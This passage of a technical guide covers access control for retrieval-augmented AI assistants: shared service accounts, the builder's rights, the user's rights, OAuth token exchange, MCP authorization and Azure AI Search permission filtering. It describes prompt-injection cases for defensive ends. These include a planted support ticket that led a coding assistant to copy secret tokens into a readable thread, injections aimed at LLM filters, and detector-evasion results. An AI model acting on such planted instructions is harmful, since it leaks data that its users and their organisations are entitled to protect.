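Each of the 24 is a disclosure, so these figures are too weak for access control, though they would be decent for a spam filter. The disclosures happened even though the test questions were plain requests, not written to fool the filter. An employee who wants the salary files can keep rewording her question until a version passes. She can also include instructions to the filter in her question. Because the filter is an LLM reading her text, it is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, the weakness it was meant to cover.

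Lorenzo and colleagues compared ARBITER with a conventional filter, which lets a document through only if its label matches the user's role. With the same LLM, the filter reached 91 percent accuracy, and they describe ARBITER as promising because it came so close. The comparison favors ARBITER, because the filter failed only when a search threshold missed the relevant document or the LLM answered from its training data, which covers the published rules of a popular game but not a company's salary files. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap may rule out ARBITER for classified documents or tightly regulated finance.

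Another approach removes restricted text before it reaches the LLM that answers. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes a system in which the operator writes rules in ordinary language, such as one to hide patients' names. The software attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning. When a question retrieves some of those passages, one LLM call removes whatever the rules cover, and a separate call answers from what remains. The redacting call doesn't include the user's question, so nothing the user types can interfere with it.

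Al Masoud and colleagues scored each answer by the share of applicable rules it respected. Their baseline put the rules, the full text and the question into a single prompt, in effect telling the model what not to reveal. It scored 0.50 on honest questions and 0.20 on questions containing an injection, while SD-RAG scored 0.83 and 0.78. SD-RAG's answers were somewhat less complete because its redaction also removed harmless details. The tests used small models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and one handwritten injection, so the exact scores may not carry over to a larger model or a more inventive attacker.

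Even a score of 0.78 means that more than a fifth of the applicable rules were broken. SD-RAG also protects the documents from Ann but not from Carl. It assumes that nobody has planted anything in the collection, and Al Masoud and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious passage could disable the redaction, since the redacting LLM has to read it.

Filters can also leak information through their refusals. Harang gives the example of a company that blocked every mention of a secret project. A user asks the assistant about "project c", then "project cass", and each time it replies that it finds no such project. When the user tries "project cassiterite", it replies that it can't discuss that, which confirms the name. Redaction can leak facts in a similar way. Al Masoud and colleagues imagine a police database that hides the names of minor offenders. Someone who asks what offence John Doe committed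 is told that "a man" failed to pay for parking, and can easily infer that the man is John Doe.

Harang concludes that guardrails are supplementary, and that developers should keep a model from leaking data by withholding the data from it. If the search never returns the project's files to this user, the assistant gives the same reply whether she guesses the project's real name or a wrong one. The developer also has to keep file names out of error messages, because a notice that Ann lacks permission to open "Redundancies, purchasing department" reveals that the file exists and what it is about.

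### Reading with a broad service account

To withhold documents from the model, the system has to read with an account that can't open them. A service account that can open everything doesn't provide this limit, but it is convenient, since the developer sets up one credential for all users and no question fails because somebody forgot to grant access.

General Analysis, a security company, demonstrated the danger in 2025 with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for other companies' software. Supabase supports row-level security, which is a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read. It also issues a service key, meant for trusted server programs, that bypasses those rules. In the demonstration, a developer had used that key to connect a coding assistant to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking LLMs to tools.

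The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. The developer later asked the assistant to show the latest tickets. The assistant read the planted one, fetched secret tokens from a table that the support staff couldn't open, and wrote them into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker could read them.

The row-level security rules were correct, but the database never applied them because of the key. A read-only connection would have blocked the write to the ticket, so the attacker would have needed another way to get the tokens out, but the assistant could still have read the tokens.

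A service account is harmless if it can open only what every user of the assistant may see. In the notation for the size of a leak, A(c) must be a subset of A(u) for every user u. An assistant that answers questions about the holiday policy and the travel rules can use an account limited to those documents, so the developer doesn't have to pass on each user's identity. The condition fails if someone gives the account access to a folder that only some users may open.

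### Reading with the builder's rights

Many companies let employees build their own assistants, and the easiest account for a builder to use is their own. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents with little or no programming, has let builders connect a data source under their own sign-in. Everyone who used the finished agent then read that source through the builder's account.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of attacks on AI agents by the company's own testers. It describes several agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The testers could misuse an employee's access by chatting with the agent, and they could often get it to hand over the credentials, which they could then use elsewhere.

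Suppose Bob builds an agent to answer questions about personnel procedures and connects it with his own account. Bob is allowed to open 900 documents, and Ann is allowed to open 300 of them. The agent can therefore show Ann up to 600 documents she has no right to see, including salary files, and Carl could get all 900 if he found an outbound channel. With the company-wide service account, those numbers would be 8,800 and 10,000.

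It is also much harder to notice, because an administrator who looks for powerful service accounts won't find one, and the store's log shows Bob reading files that Bob may read. If Bob moves to a job with wider access, the agent gains that access too, even though nobody has changed the agent. Bob may believe he has shared only some answers about parental leave, when he has let the whole company use his access through the agent. NVIDIA's testers recommend limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of whoever is using it at the time.

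### Reading with the requesting user's rights

When the assistant reads with Ann's rights, every document it retrieves is one that she may open, so nothing can leak to her.

This argument holds however the LLM behaves. The model might obey Carl's email, fall for a trick of Ann's or produce a file name at random. In each case the store receives a request in Ann's name, checks whether she is on the ACL and refuses if she isn't. An attack can change what the assistant requests, but the access check is ordinary code that doesn't read the email. If the company replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the figures from Gray Swan suggest that Carl's chances of hijacking the model would rise steeply, but the assistant still couldn't show Ann any document she isn't allowed to read.

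When attacking systems, NVIDIA's testers routinely got past instructions in the prompt and second models that judged inputs or outputs, often by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. They also conclude that a control has to operate outside the model and outside anything the model can influence.

The argument depends on the rest of the software. Ann's identity has to come from her sign-in and never from text the LLM writes, because otherwise a planted document could make the assistant search as Bob. Every read has to go through the check, including reads by tools that open attachments or run code. The ACLs have to be correct. The LLM must also not have received the restricted text some other way, such as from another user's conversation or extra training on company files. In the *Dungeons & Dragons* test, the label check kept forbidden documents out of the prompt, but the LLM still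 answered some forbidden questions from what it had learned in training.

Using the requester's rights takes more work to build than a single shared account, because the software has to pass each user's identity to every store it reads. It also complicates caching and scheduled jobs. Two employees who ask the same question may get different answers, so the assistant has to check access before reusing one employee's answer for the other. A summary that runs at four in the morning has no signed-in user whose rights it can use. Developers are tempted to bring back a service account for such jobs, which reintroduces the leak that using the requester's rights prevented.

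### When the user's own rights are too broad

Advocates of capabilities, which Hardy came to prefer, raise a serious objection: the store checks whether Ann may open a file, but not whether she wanted the assistant to open it. Her question about the contract requires one document, perhaps a few, but her credentials give access to 1,200. Anyone who controls the model's output can have the assistant open any of them, so Carl can exploit Ann's account as he would a service account with access to the same 1,200 documents.

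This is correct, as the Supabase case illustrates. A developer is usually entitled to read every table in her own project, so the planted ticket would probably have worked just as well if the assistant had connected with her personal rights instead of the service key. A connection that could open only the tickets table would have stopped the attack.

The answer, then, is to give the assistant less than the user has. Let G be the set of documents granted for the task. The most that can leak to a recipient r becomes

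(A(Ann) ∩ G) − A(r),

the documents that Ann may open and the grant covers, less those that r may open anyway. The store has to check both conditions. If it honoured the grant alone, a careless grant could give Ann files that aren't hers to read, and the leak to the user would reopen.

Suppose the company keeps 40 supplier contracts in a folder, all of which Ann may open.

| Rights used for the reads | Most that can leak to Ann | Most that can leak to Carl, given an outbound channel |
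|---|---|---|
| Company-wide service account | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Bob's, as the builder | 600 | 900 |
| Ann's | 0 | 1,200 |
| Ann's, limited to the contracts folder | 0 | 40 |
| Ann's, limited to one contract she selects | 0 | 1 |

Narrowing the grant also reduces the number of people who can attack. An assistant that can read only the contracts folder can't read Ann's mail, so Carl's email never enters the prompt. He would have to get his instructions into a contract, which is possible if his firm drafts it, but at a greater risk of discovery.

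Deciding what the grant should cover is difficult. Ann could select the documents herself, but she asked the assistant because she didn't know where the answer was. If the assistant asks her to approve each new file, she will soon approve every request without looking, including Carl's.

A developer can decide in advance what an assistant can read, and Harang recommends separate assistants for common classes of question. But an assistant that can read only contracts can't fully answer "Can we afford to renew?", which also requires the budget. The company can add access to the budget, then to the sales forecast, and after a year of such additions the assistant may have nearly the same access as Ann.

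Software can also set the scope for each request. Before the assistant opens any document, an LLM receives only Ann's question and lists the folders the task seems to need. The system then limits reads to those folders. Carl can't influence the list because the LLM hasn't read his text yet. But the LLM can misjudge the task, and some tasks don't allow a list in advance. If Ann asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in her newest message, the LLM can't tell which files it will need until it has read the message, and by then Carl's text may be in the prompt.

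Time limits are easier to impose. NVIDIA's testers advise giving an agent a short-lived token with narrow permissions and revoking it when the task ends, so that an instruction left in the agent's memory can't be carried out with that token later.

None of this helps when the attacker wants the documents that the task requires. The 40 contracts contain the prices that Carl's competitors charge, which may be all he wants. The assistant has to read those contracts for its task, so Carl needs only one answer from it to get the prices.

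### Keeping training and filters as added layers

Access rights give no further protection to documents the grant covers, so a model that ignores the instructions in Carl's email most of the time is well worth having. The same applies to false answers, as with the fake sales report in *ConfusedPilot*, where the reader was entitled to see every document involved.

Safeguards around the model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. When Anthropic attacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attempts succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic combined a probe that checks incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attackers who had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios succeeded in 11 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with them.

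A company shouldn't read zero failures in 129 scenarios as a guarantee. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The benefit of safeguards also varies with the setting. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that they cut the breach rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 percent to 57.1 percent, a rate few security officers would accept.

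A developer can't estimate how often a stack of filters will fail by multiplying their individual failure rates, because the same wording may pass several of them. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that flag injected text. Their adapted attacks beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time, and combining several guardrails didn't stop the attacks. Much of the successful text looked like an ordinary office note, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably send most of the planted documents.

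Screening's one advantage over access rights is that it looks at the content. If someone has shared the salary folder too widely by mistake, access rights won't help, but a filter that compares the answer with Ann's role might detect that a purchasing clerk is about to receive a list of salaries. Harang reports that people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions, and that RAG systems are very good at finding the documents people forgot to protect. He suggests that, before giving employees the assistant, the company use it to search for sensitive subjects and correct the permissions on whatever turns up.

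## Passing the user's identity to the document store

The assistant and the document store usually run on different servers, so the store can apply Ann's rights only if the assistant can prove that it is acting on her behalf. Any program can send Ann's name, so the assistant instead sends a token that the store can verify.

Many of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service on a user's behalf. The identity service, which OAuth calls the authorization server, issues the tokens.

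### From Ann's sign-in to the search result

An access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of named fields, called claims, signed by the issuer. The subject (`sub`) is the person the token represents, and the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept it. The scope (`scope`) lists the kinds of action the token permits. Services must reject the token after its expiry time (`exp`).

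Suppose Ann signs in at 9:00. The identity service gives her browser a token for the assistant, and at 9:05 the browser sends that token with her question about the contract. The assistant checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time to confirm that Ann is asking. It can't use this token at the store, because the store isn't its audience, so it exchanges the token at the identity service for a second one, which it attaches to the search.

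| Claim | Token from Ann's sign-in | Token for the store |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ann | Ann |
| Audience | The assistant | The document store |
| Scope | Ask questions | Read files |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 9:06 |

The store checks the second token the same way, looks up Ann's groups, and returns only passages from documents whose ACLs include her. The subject has to be Ann throughout, or the store would check the wrong rights.

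### Exchanging the token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program trades one token for another. Ann's assistant would send the identity service these fields:

| Field | Content in Ann's case |
|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | The token from Ann's sign-in |
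| `actor_token` (optional) | A token that identifies the assistant |
| `resource` or `audience` (optional) | The store's address or name |
| `scope` (optional) | Read files |

Another field gives each token's type. The assistant normally proves its own identity too, for example with a secret it shares with the identity service. The standard lets each company decide whether to require this, but warns that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

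If the request is valid and the company's policy allows it, the identity service returns the new token, its type, and usually its lifetime in seconds. In one of the standard's examples the lifetime is 60 seconds, which is plenty for a search.

If the assistant sends only Ann's token, the result is what the standard calls impersonation. The new token names only Ann, and the store can't tell her assistant from Ann herself. If the assistant also sends its own token, the identity service can issue a token for delegation, which names both. An extra claim, `act` (for "actor"), records the assistant:

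```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "ann",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1791363960,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

(`iss` is the issuer, and `exp` counts seconds from the start of 1970.)

The store still checks Ann's rights, because she is the subject, but it can now log that the assistant opened the file for her. If somebody reads 40 contracts in her name overnight, the company knows whether to examine her laptop or the assistant. The store can also apply stricter rules to the assistant than to the user. For example, it could let Bob open salary files himself but refuse when the assistant tries to open them for him.

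Sometimes the assistant hands part of a job to another agent, which exchanges the token again. The new `act` claim names that agent and contains the earlier `act` claim, so the token records the whole chain. The standard doesn't allow the store to base access decisions on any actor but the latest. A company that wants to keep an untrusted agent out of the chain therefore has to make the identity service refuse the exchange. Ann's sign-in token can help by listing who may act for her in a `may_act` claim.

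Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the old one, and revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one. If someone steals the store's token, its short lifetime may be the only limit on how long they can use it.

Microsoft's identity platform offers a similar exchange, called the "on-behalf-of flow". As Microsoft describes it, the assistant sends Ann's token in a field called `assertion`, together with its own ID, a secret or certificate, the scope it wants, and `requested_token_use` set to `on_behalf_of`. The new token carries only permissions the user has delegated, never the application's own roles, so the assistant can't add its rights to Ann's. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation has no `act` claim, but it identifies the application in its `appid` claim.

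The flow can fail when a company requires a second sign-in factor to open certain files, because Ann has no way to enter a code on the assistant's server. The identity service then returns the error `interaction_required`, which the assistant must pass back to Ann's browser so she can complete the check there.

### Why a store should refuse another service's token

The assistant could skip the exchange and pass on the token from Ann's sign-in. This saves a request, but a correctly built store will refuse the token because its audience is the assistant. A developer in a hurry may be tempted to turn off the store's audience check.

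Suppose Ann also orders lunch from an outside firm's website and signs in there with her company account. The website receives a token with Ann as the subject and itself as the audience. If the store ignored the audience, someone at the lunch firm could send the store that token and read Ann's 1,200 documents. The signature is genuine, the token hasn't expired, and Ann is on the ACLs, so only an audience check would reject the token.

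Issuing one token for both the assistant and the store causes a milder form of the same problem. Any program that receives the token to call one can also call the other, and the store's log won't show which program used it.

Passing on a token is less risky if Ann's browser obtained it for the store and the assistant only forwards it. The token then has the correct audience, but it may still identify only Ann and not the assistant.

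Some consumer agents don't use delegated tokens. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes agents that collect a customer's password and one-time code and sign in as the customer. The website records an ordinary human login, so if an order goes wrong, the business's logs show only the customer and not that an agent was involved. JPMorgan Chase responded in October 2026 by blocking outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts.

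### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP, the standard for linking LLMs to tools, puts another program between the assistant and the document store. This program, the MCP server, offers the assistant tools such as a contract search and calls the store itself. Developers call it token passthrough when the server forwards the assistant's token to the store without checking that the token was issued for the server.

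Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the 28 July 2026 revision, forbids this. An MCP server must check that the identity service issued each token for that server, and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". The assistant must name the server it wants a token for in the `resource` field, as in a token exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that an MCP server calling another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

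Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons against token passthrough. Passthrough can bypass limits and monitoring that depend on the token's audience. The store's log may attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. An attacker who breaks into one service can also reuse the tokens found there at every other service that accepts them.

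The ban doesn't guarantee that the store checks Ann's rights, because the separate token it requires for the store doesn't have to name Ann. An MCP server could verify her token, then search with a service key that gives access to everything, like the one in the Supabase demonstration, and still comply with the ban. The specification tells servers to ensure that no unauthorised party receives data, but it leaves the method to the developer. A company buying an MCP server should therefore ask whose name is in the second token.

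Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's computer should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings available to the program on that machine. On Ann's laptop, those credentials would normally be hers. If the company later moves the program to a shared machine, everyone who uses it gets whatever access the credentials stored there allow, so the program is in effect using a service account.

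### Stores run by other companies

Ann's company may keep its contracts with an outside provider whose own authorization server won't accept the company's tokens directly. The provider often already trusts the company's identity service, because employees use it to sign in. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes using that trust to let the assistant get an access token for the provider's store, through a token exchange at the company's identity service.

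The proposal also lets the company see the connection. SC Media's *No more blind trust* explains that an application often issues a token directly to an agent, so the company's administrators see Ann's sign-in but not the agent's access. If the request goes through the company's identity service, they can log it and apply a policy to it. The article's main source for these benefits is Parecki, who works at Okta, which sells identity services. The article also reports that MCP has adopted the method as an official extension. The IETF, which publishes OAuth, still listed the proposal as a draft in its *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* status list in June 2026.

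Other proposals from 2026 also build on existing standards. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, describe how to apply OAuth to agents without defining a new protocol. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications use the `act` claim inconsistently across kinds of token, so a company that combines several vendors' products can't assume that every log will show when an assistant was acting for somebody.

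The US standards institute NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

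### Azure AI Search and its two headers

Azure AI Search is a Microsoft service that can hold the index for a RAG system. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes a feature, still in preview in the version of May 2026, that filters search results by the user's rights. A simplified request for Ann looks like this:

```
POST /indexes/company-files/docs/search
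Authorization: Bearer [the application's token]
x-ms-query-source-authorization: [Ann's token]

{ "search": "contract renewal date" }
```

The first header shows that the assistant may query the index. The second identifies Ann. A document appears in the results only if both checks succeed. Microsoft explains in a companion guide that an assistant using the on-behalf-of flow must request Ann's token specifically for the search service. The second header takes the token without the word "Bearer" in front.

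The service then builds the filter itself. It reads Ann's user ID from her token, asks Microsoft's directory which groups she belongs to, and compares both with the permissions stored alongside each document. One match is enough. If the contract's list includes the purchasing group but not Ann by name, she still gets it. (The stored permissions are copies with their own size limits and delays.)

The service adds its filter to whatever filter the application sends, so the restriction applies even if the application's query omits it. If the assistant had to write the filter, a programmer could forget it in one of several search functions, or an LLM that composes whole queries could leave it out after reading Carl's email.

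The developer still has to set up the filter correctly. The service applies it only if the index has the permission option switched on. Microsoft's ACL guide also has examples that use the same placeholder token in both headers, while the companion guide separates the application's token from the user's. A developer who copied the ACL example and used the application's token in both headers could end up filtering by the application's rights, the same problem as in Hardy's compiler, which used its own permissions when acting for a user.

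### When the user's token is missing

In the May and August 2025 preview versions of the Azure feature, a request without a user token returned all documents if it used a service key or came from an application with a suitable role. Microsoft warns that applications that didn't check for the token could have accidentally exposed results to users.

Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 documents are open to every employee, and a programmer adds a "related documents" panel to the assistant but forgets the second header. Under the old behavior, the panel could show Ann any of the 10,000. It would still pass a quick test, because the search would return plenty of sensible results.

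Microsoft changed this in November 2025. In every version that supports ACLs, the filter now applies even when a request has only a service key. A request without a user token therefore returns only documents that are open to everyone. In the example, the panel could show at most the 200. The programmer would probably notice that contracts were missing and find the mistake.

Developers can apply the same rule to any document store. If the user's identity is missing or can't be verified, the read must return only documents that are open to every user.

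Programmers often break this rule in code that handles errors. The assistant tries to search as Ann, the token exchange fails, and the code retries with a service account so that she gets an answer. That fallback gives the assistant its broadest access when it can't establish who is asking. An employee who wants the salary files could try to make the exchange fail, such as by letting her session expire before asking.

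The rule also covers failures inside the store. If Azure AI Search can't evaluate the permissions, for example because the directory is unavailable, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results. A directory outage can therefore stop the assistant from answering questions about company files. This is inconvenient but repairable, unlike the disclosure of a salary to Ann.

If Ann's token is missing and the search returns only public documents, such as the travel rules, the LLM may wrongly tell her that the company has no contract with Carl's firm. The assistant should check for a valid token before it searches and ask Ann to sign in again if it doesn't find one. MCP supports this by requiring servers to return error code 401 for an invalid or expired token, which the assistant's software can tell apart from an empty result.

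Administrators sometimes need to see every document, for instance to find out why one doesn't appear for Ann. Azure allows this through a third header, `x-ms-enable-elevated-read`, which turns the filter off for callers with a special permission. The role for programs that write to the index, Search Index Data Contributor, includes that permission. If the indexing program and the assistant share one identity, the assistant can also turn off the filter. Giving the assistant a separate identity that can only read the index prevents this.

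### Keeping tokens out of the prompt

An LLM can search for a contract without receiving a token. It produces the search words, and ordinary code finds the token for the user's session and adds it to the request. The code should also set the headers, so that the model's output can't enable administrator access.

If the token were in the prompt, a planted document could contain an instruction to copy the token into a link. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If Carl obtained one and could reach the store over the network, he could query the store himself until the token expired. The model's training and any filters around it would not stop him, because his queries would not go through the model. Some systems reduce this risk by binding each token to a cryptographic key held by the program, so that a thief would need both. According to Help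 Net Security, the identity company Descope does this in a new product for consumer agents.

Tokens can also reach a prompt indirectly. A tool may print its full request in an error message, which the assistant then passes to the model. A script that the assistant runs may be able to read tokens from files or from the program's environment, as the script in the Enron test took SSH keys from the disk. MCP forbids putting tokens in the query part of a web address, which software often writes to logs.

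The LLM shouldn't supply the user's identity. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers give each piece of unfinished work a label, such as a workflow number, and the assistant sends the label back with its next request. The LLM can fill in any label, including one from another user's workflow. MCP therefore advises servers to store the work under the user ID from the verified token and to reject a label that belongs to someone else.

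Some websites accept only a password. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a 1Password product for use with Anthropic's Claude. The user approves the sign-in with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password on the page. The company says the password never enters the model or its memory. That would prevent an attacker from using a planted document to steal the password through the model, but after the sign-in the agent can still open anything the account can.

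### Asking for read-only, narrow scopes

A scope limits what the assistant may do with Ann's rights. With a scope such as `files:read`, the store lets the assistant read files for Ann but not change, share or delete them. An assistant that only answers questions needs no broader scope.

The store has to check its ACLs as well as the token's scopes. `files:read` covers reading in general, but the store still has to decide whether Ann may read a particular file. MCP's guidance lists, as a common mistake, trusting a token's scopes without a further check on the server.

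Broad scopes make a stolen token more useful to an attacker. In MCP's example, an assistant has a token with full rights over files, databases and administration because the server advertised every scope it had and the assistant requested them all. Under the specification, a client requests everything on the server's published list if the server doesn't state which scopes a request needs, so the server's operator should publish only a minimal set.

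If the assistant tries to save a file with a read-only token, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the assistant can then request a new token that includes it. MCP recommends that the new request also include the scopes the assistant already had, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. As a result, the assistant's access tends to grow over a long session. Using a separate token for each task, as NVIDIA's testers recommend, would prevent this.

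On Microsoft's platform, the request may not narrow the assistant's permissions. The companion guide to Azure AI Search tells developers to request the scope `.default`, which covers every delegated permission already approved for the application on that service. The limit then depends on what the administrator approved when registering the assistant, so permissions it doesn't need should be removed there.

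### Agents that run without a user

Suppose the assistant prepares a summary for Ann at 4 a.m. every day of supplier contracts that are about to run out. Her sign-in token from the previous day has expired, and she is asleep and can't sign in again.

The assistant can keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. RFC 8693 allows the identity service to issue a refresh token for work that continues when the user isn't present. In Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, the assistant gets one by requesting the scope `offline_access`. The new access tokens still identify Ann, so the store checks her rights as before.

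The assistant's server now holds long-lived credentials for everyone with a scheduled job, and a thief could steal them. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a partial remedy, in which the agent must also present its own credential to use a refresh token, so a thief needs both. The company should still revoke the refresh token when Ann cancels the job or leaves. If the identity service requires a second factor at four in the morning, the job has to pause until she provides it.

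Alternatively, the agent can use its own identity. According to Microsoft, an autonomous agent, which runs without a user's token, receives access tokens that name the agent as the subject. The store then checks the agent's rights, so this is a service account, though the log at least identifies the agent. Its access can also be very broad. The sample request in Microsoft's instructions for autonomous agents is for an administrator to approve `User.Read.All`, a permission to read the profile of every user in the organisation. The same instructions describe giving an agent its own user account, which a company could add to the ACL of only the folder the job needs.

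An agent with its own identity can't exchange its own token for one that represents a user, because Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow accepts only users' tokens. Without this restriction, anyone who took over the agent could use it to reach any employee's files.

The assistant can also wait for the user. Help Net Security describes an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and sends the customer an approval request, which she can answer from her phone in the morning. The assistant could start Ann's summary when she signs in.

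| How the job gets access | Rights that the store checks | Most that can leak to Carl, given an outbound channel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's refresh token | Ann's | 1,200 | The server stores a long-lived credential |
| The agent's own account, limited to the contracts folder | The agent's | 40 | Anyone who receives the summary may learn about contracts they can't open |
| A new token when Ann signs in | Ann's | 1,200 | The summary arrives later |

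Waiting for Ann is the best default for a summary that only she reads, since it requires no stored credential and she probably won't notice the delay. A refresh token makes sense when the work takes hours or has to finish before she arrives. The agent's own account suits material that every recipient is allowed to open, such as a weekly digest of changes to the travel rules.

An assistant that prepares nightly summaries for many employees should run the job separately for each person, with that person's token and an empty prompt. If it prepared Bob's summary and then Ann's in the same conversation, Bob's salary files would still be in the prompt when the model wrote Ann's, even though the store had checked every read correctly.

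## Keeping permissions correct in indexes, caches and other copies

Suppose Ann moves from purchasing to marketing at 10 a.m., and an administrator removes her from the ACLs of the supplier contracts. At 11 a.m. she asks the assistant about Carl's firm. Her token is genuine and identifies her, and the search checks it correctly. She still gets the firm's contract because the search runs on the index, which holds the previous night's ACLs.

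The token only identifies the user. According to Microsoft's overview of access control in Azure AI Search, a change to permissions in the document store doesn't affect search results until a program copies the change to the index.

Cached answers, prompt logs and saved summaries have the same weakness. They can contain parts of a contract, and they don't change when somebody edits the contract's ACL.

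### Searching the store or searching a copy

Instead of using an index, the assistant can send Ann's question to the document store, which searches its own files with her rights. Microsoft offers this for SharePoint and strongly recommends it for assistants that answer from SharePoint files. The content stays in SharePoint, so SharePoint's permissions, shared links and policies govern every search.

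An index can hold only the permission rules that the indexing program can copy. Microsoft's guide to indexing SharePoint lists several that its program can't, including links open to everyone in the organisation, guest access, and information management policies. Some of these gaps are inconvenient but safe. For example, an employee who can open a file only through a company-wide link won't find it in the index. But if a policy blocks access to a file, the index could still return text that SharePoint would have withheld.

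Companies still build indexes because they make searching fast and can combine several stores. One lookup can cover SharePoint, mail and a contracts database and rank all the passages on one scale. With live queries, the assistant has to wait for the slowest store and then merge lists whose scores aren't comparable. The results also depend on each store's own search, which may only match keywords. Microsoft charges separately for its live SharePoint search.

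| | Live query | Index with copied ACLs |
|---|---|---|
| When a revocation takes effect | When the store applies it | After the next update of the index |
| Speed | That of the slowest store | One lookup |
| Searching several stores | Separate lists to merge | One ranked list |
| Permission rules covered | All that the store enforces | Those the indexing program can copy |

A developer can also combine the two. The assistant searches the index, then asks the store whether Ann may open each of the ten documents, and puts only the permitted ones into the prompt. Ten permission checks usually take less work than a live search, and they catch any revocation that hasn't reached the index. A document that Ann has just gained access to will still be missing until the next update, but this doesn't leak anything. Because even a brief exposure of salary files does harm, it is safer to leave them out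 of the index and query the store for them.

### Copying the ACLs along with the text

When a RAG system shows people documents they shouldn't see, NVIDIA's testers commonly find one of three causes. The permissions in the source may have been wrong, and the index copied the error. The program that copied the documents may have used a read token with too much access, and the index didn't preserve the rules on who may open each document. Or the permissions may have changed since the program copied them.

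A broad token is hard to avoid. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer can't use a person's delegated rights to copy ACLs, so it needs the application's own permissions, usually `Sites.FullControl.All`. The narrower `Sites.Selected` gives the application no access until an administrator grants it each site. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes using `Sites.Selected` for a customer with highly sensitive files. If Ann's company grants the application only the contracts site and the travel rules, no later mistake in the index can expose a salary file.

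Whatever token it uses, the program has to record who may open each document. SharePoint permissions pass down from site to library to folder to file unless someone breaks the inheritance, so the program works out the resulting access control list for each file. It then has to attach a copy of that list to every passage, which means 80 copies for a contract split into 80 passages.

Microsoft warns that if a passage lacks ACL fields, the search can't return it to the right caller, so this mistake hides text. A mistake with sensitivity labels, which are marks such as "Confidential" that carry their own access rules, can expose text instead. If the developer forgets to copy the label to each passage, the search doesn't filter those passages by label. Employees will complain about missing contracts, but few will report seeing ones they shouldn't.

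The list should identify people by a permanent ID. Microsoft's engineers advise against using email addresses because they change. If Ann left and the company gave her address to a new employee, an index that matched on addresses would give that employee Ann's access.

Azure AI Search also limits the number of ACL entries it supports, each of which sets the rights of one user or group. Microsoft gives the limit as 32 for each file or directory in Azure Data Lake Storage Gen2, a storage service for large collections of data, and 1,000 for each SharePoint file. It warns that the search may not enforce permissions beyond the limit.

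If the extra entries only grant access, the people they name can't find a document they are allowed to open. But some permission systems also let an entry withhold access, for example from one member of a permitted group, and ignoring that entry could expose the document. The warning doesn't distinguish between these cases. A company can usually stay under the 32-entry limit by using groups, which Microsoft recommends anyway, because a purchasing group of forty buyers takes up only one entry.

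### How long a revoked permission keeps working

Suppose administrators revoke 20 permissions a day, spread evenly, and the index copies the ACLs once a day. A revocation waits 12 hours on average before it takes effect. Just before the update 20 are waiting and just after it none are, so on average the index fails to enforce 10 at any moment. For r revocations a day and T days between updates, the average is

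N = rT / 2.

| Time between updates | Longest wait | Average number of revocations not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 days | 70 |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 10 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.03 |

The update schedule matters far more than the speed of the software. *Beyond Similarity Search*, a 2026 paper on RAG databases, found that when separate systems held a document's metadata and its vector, the two updates were an average of 3.54 milliseconds apart.

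The formula gives every revocation the same weight, whether it covers a single travel form or the whole salary folder. It also assumes that every update succeeds. If one nightly run fails, the longest wait becomes two days.

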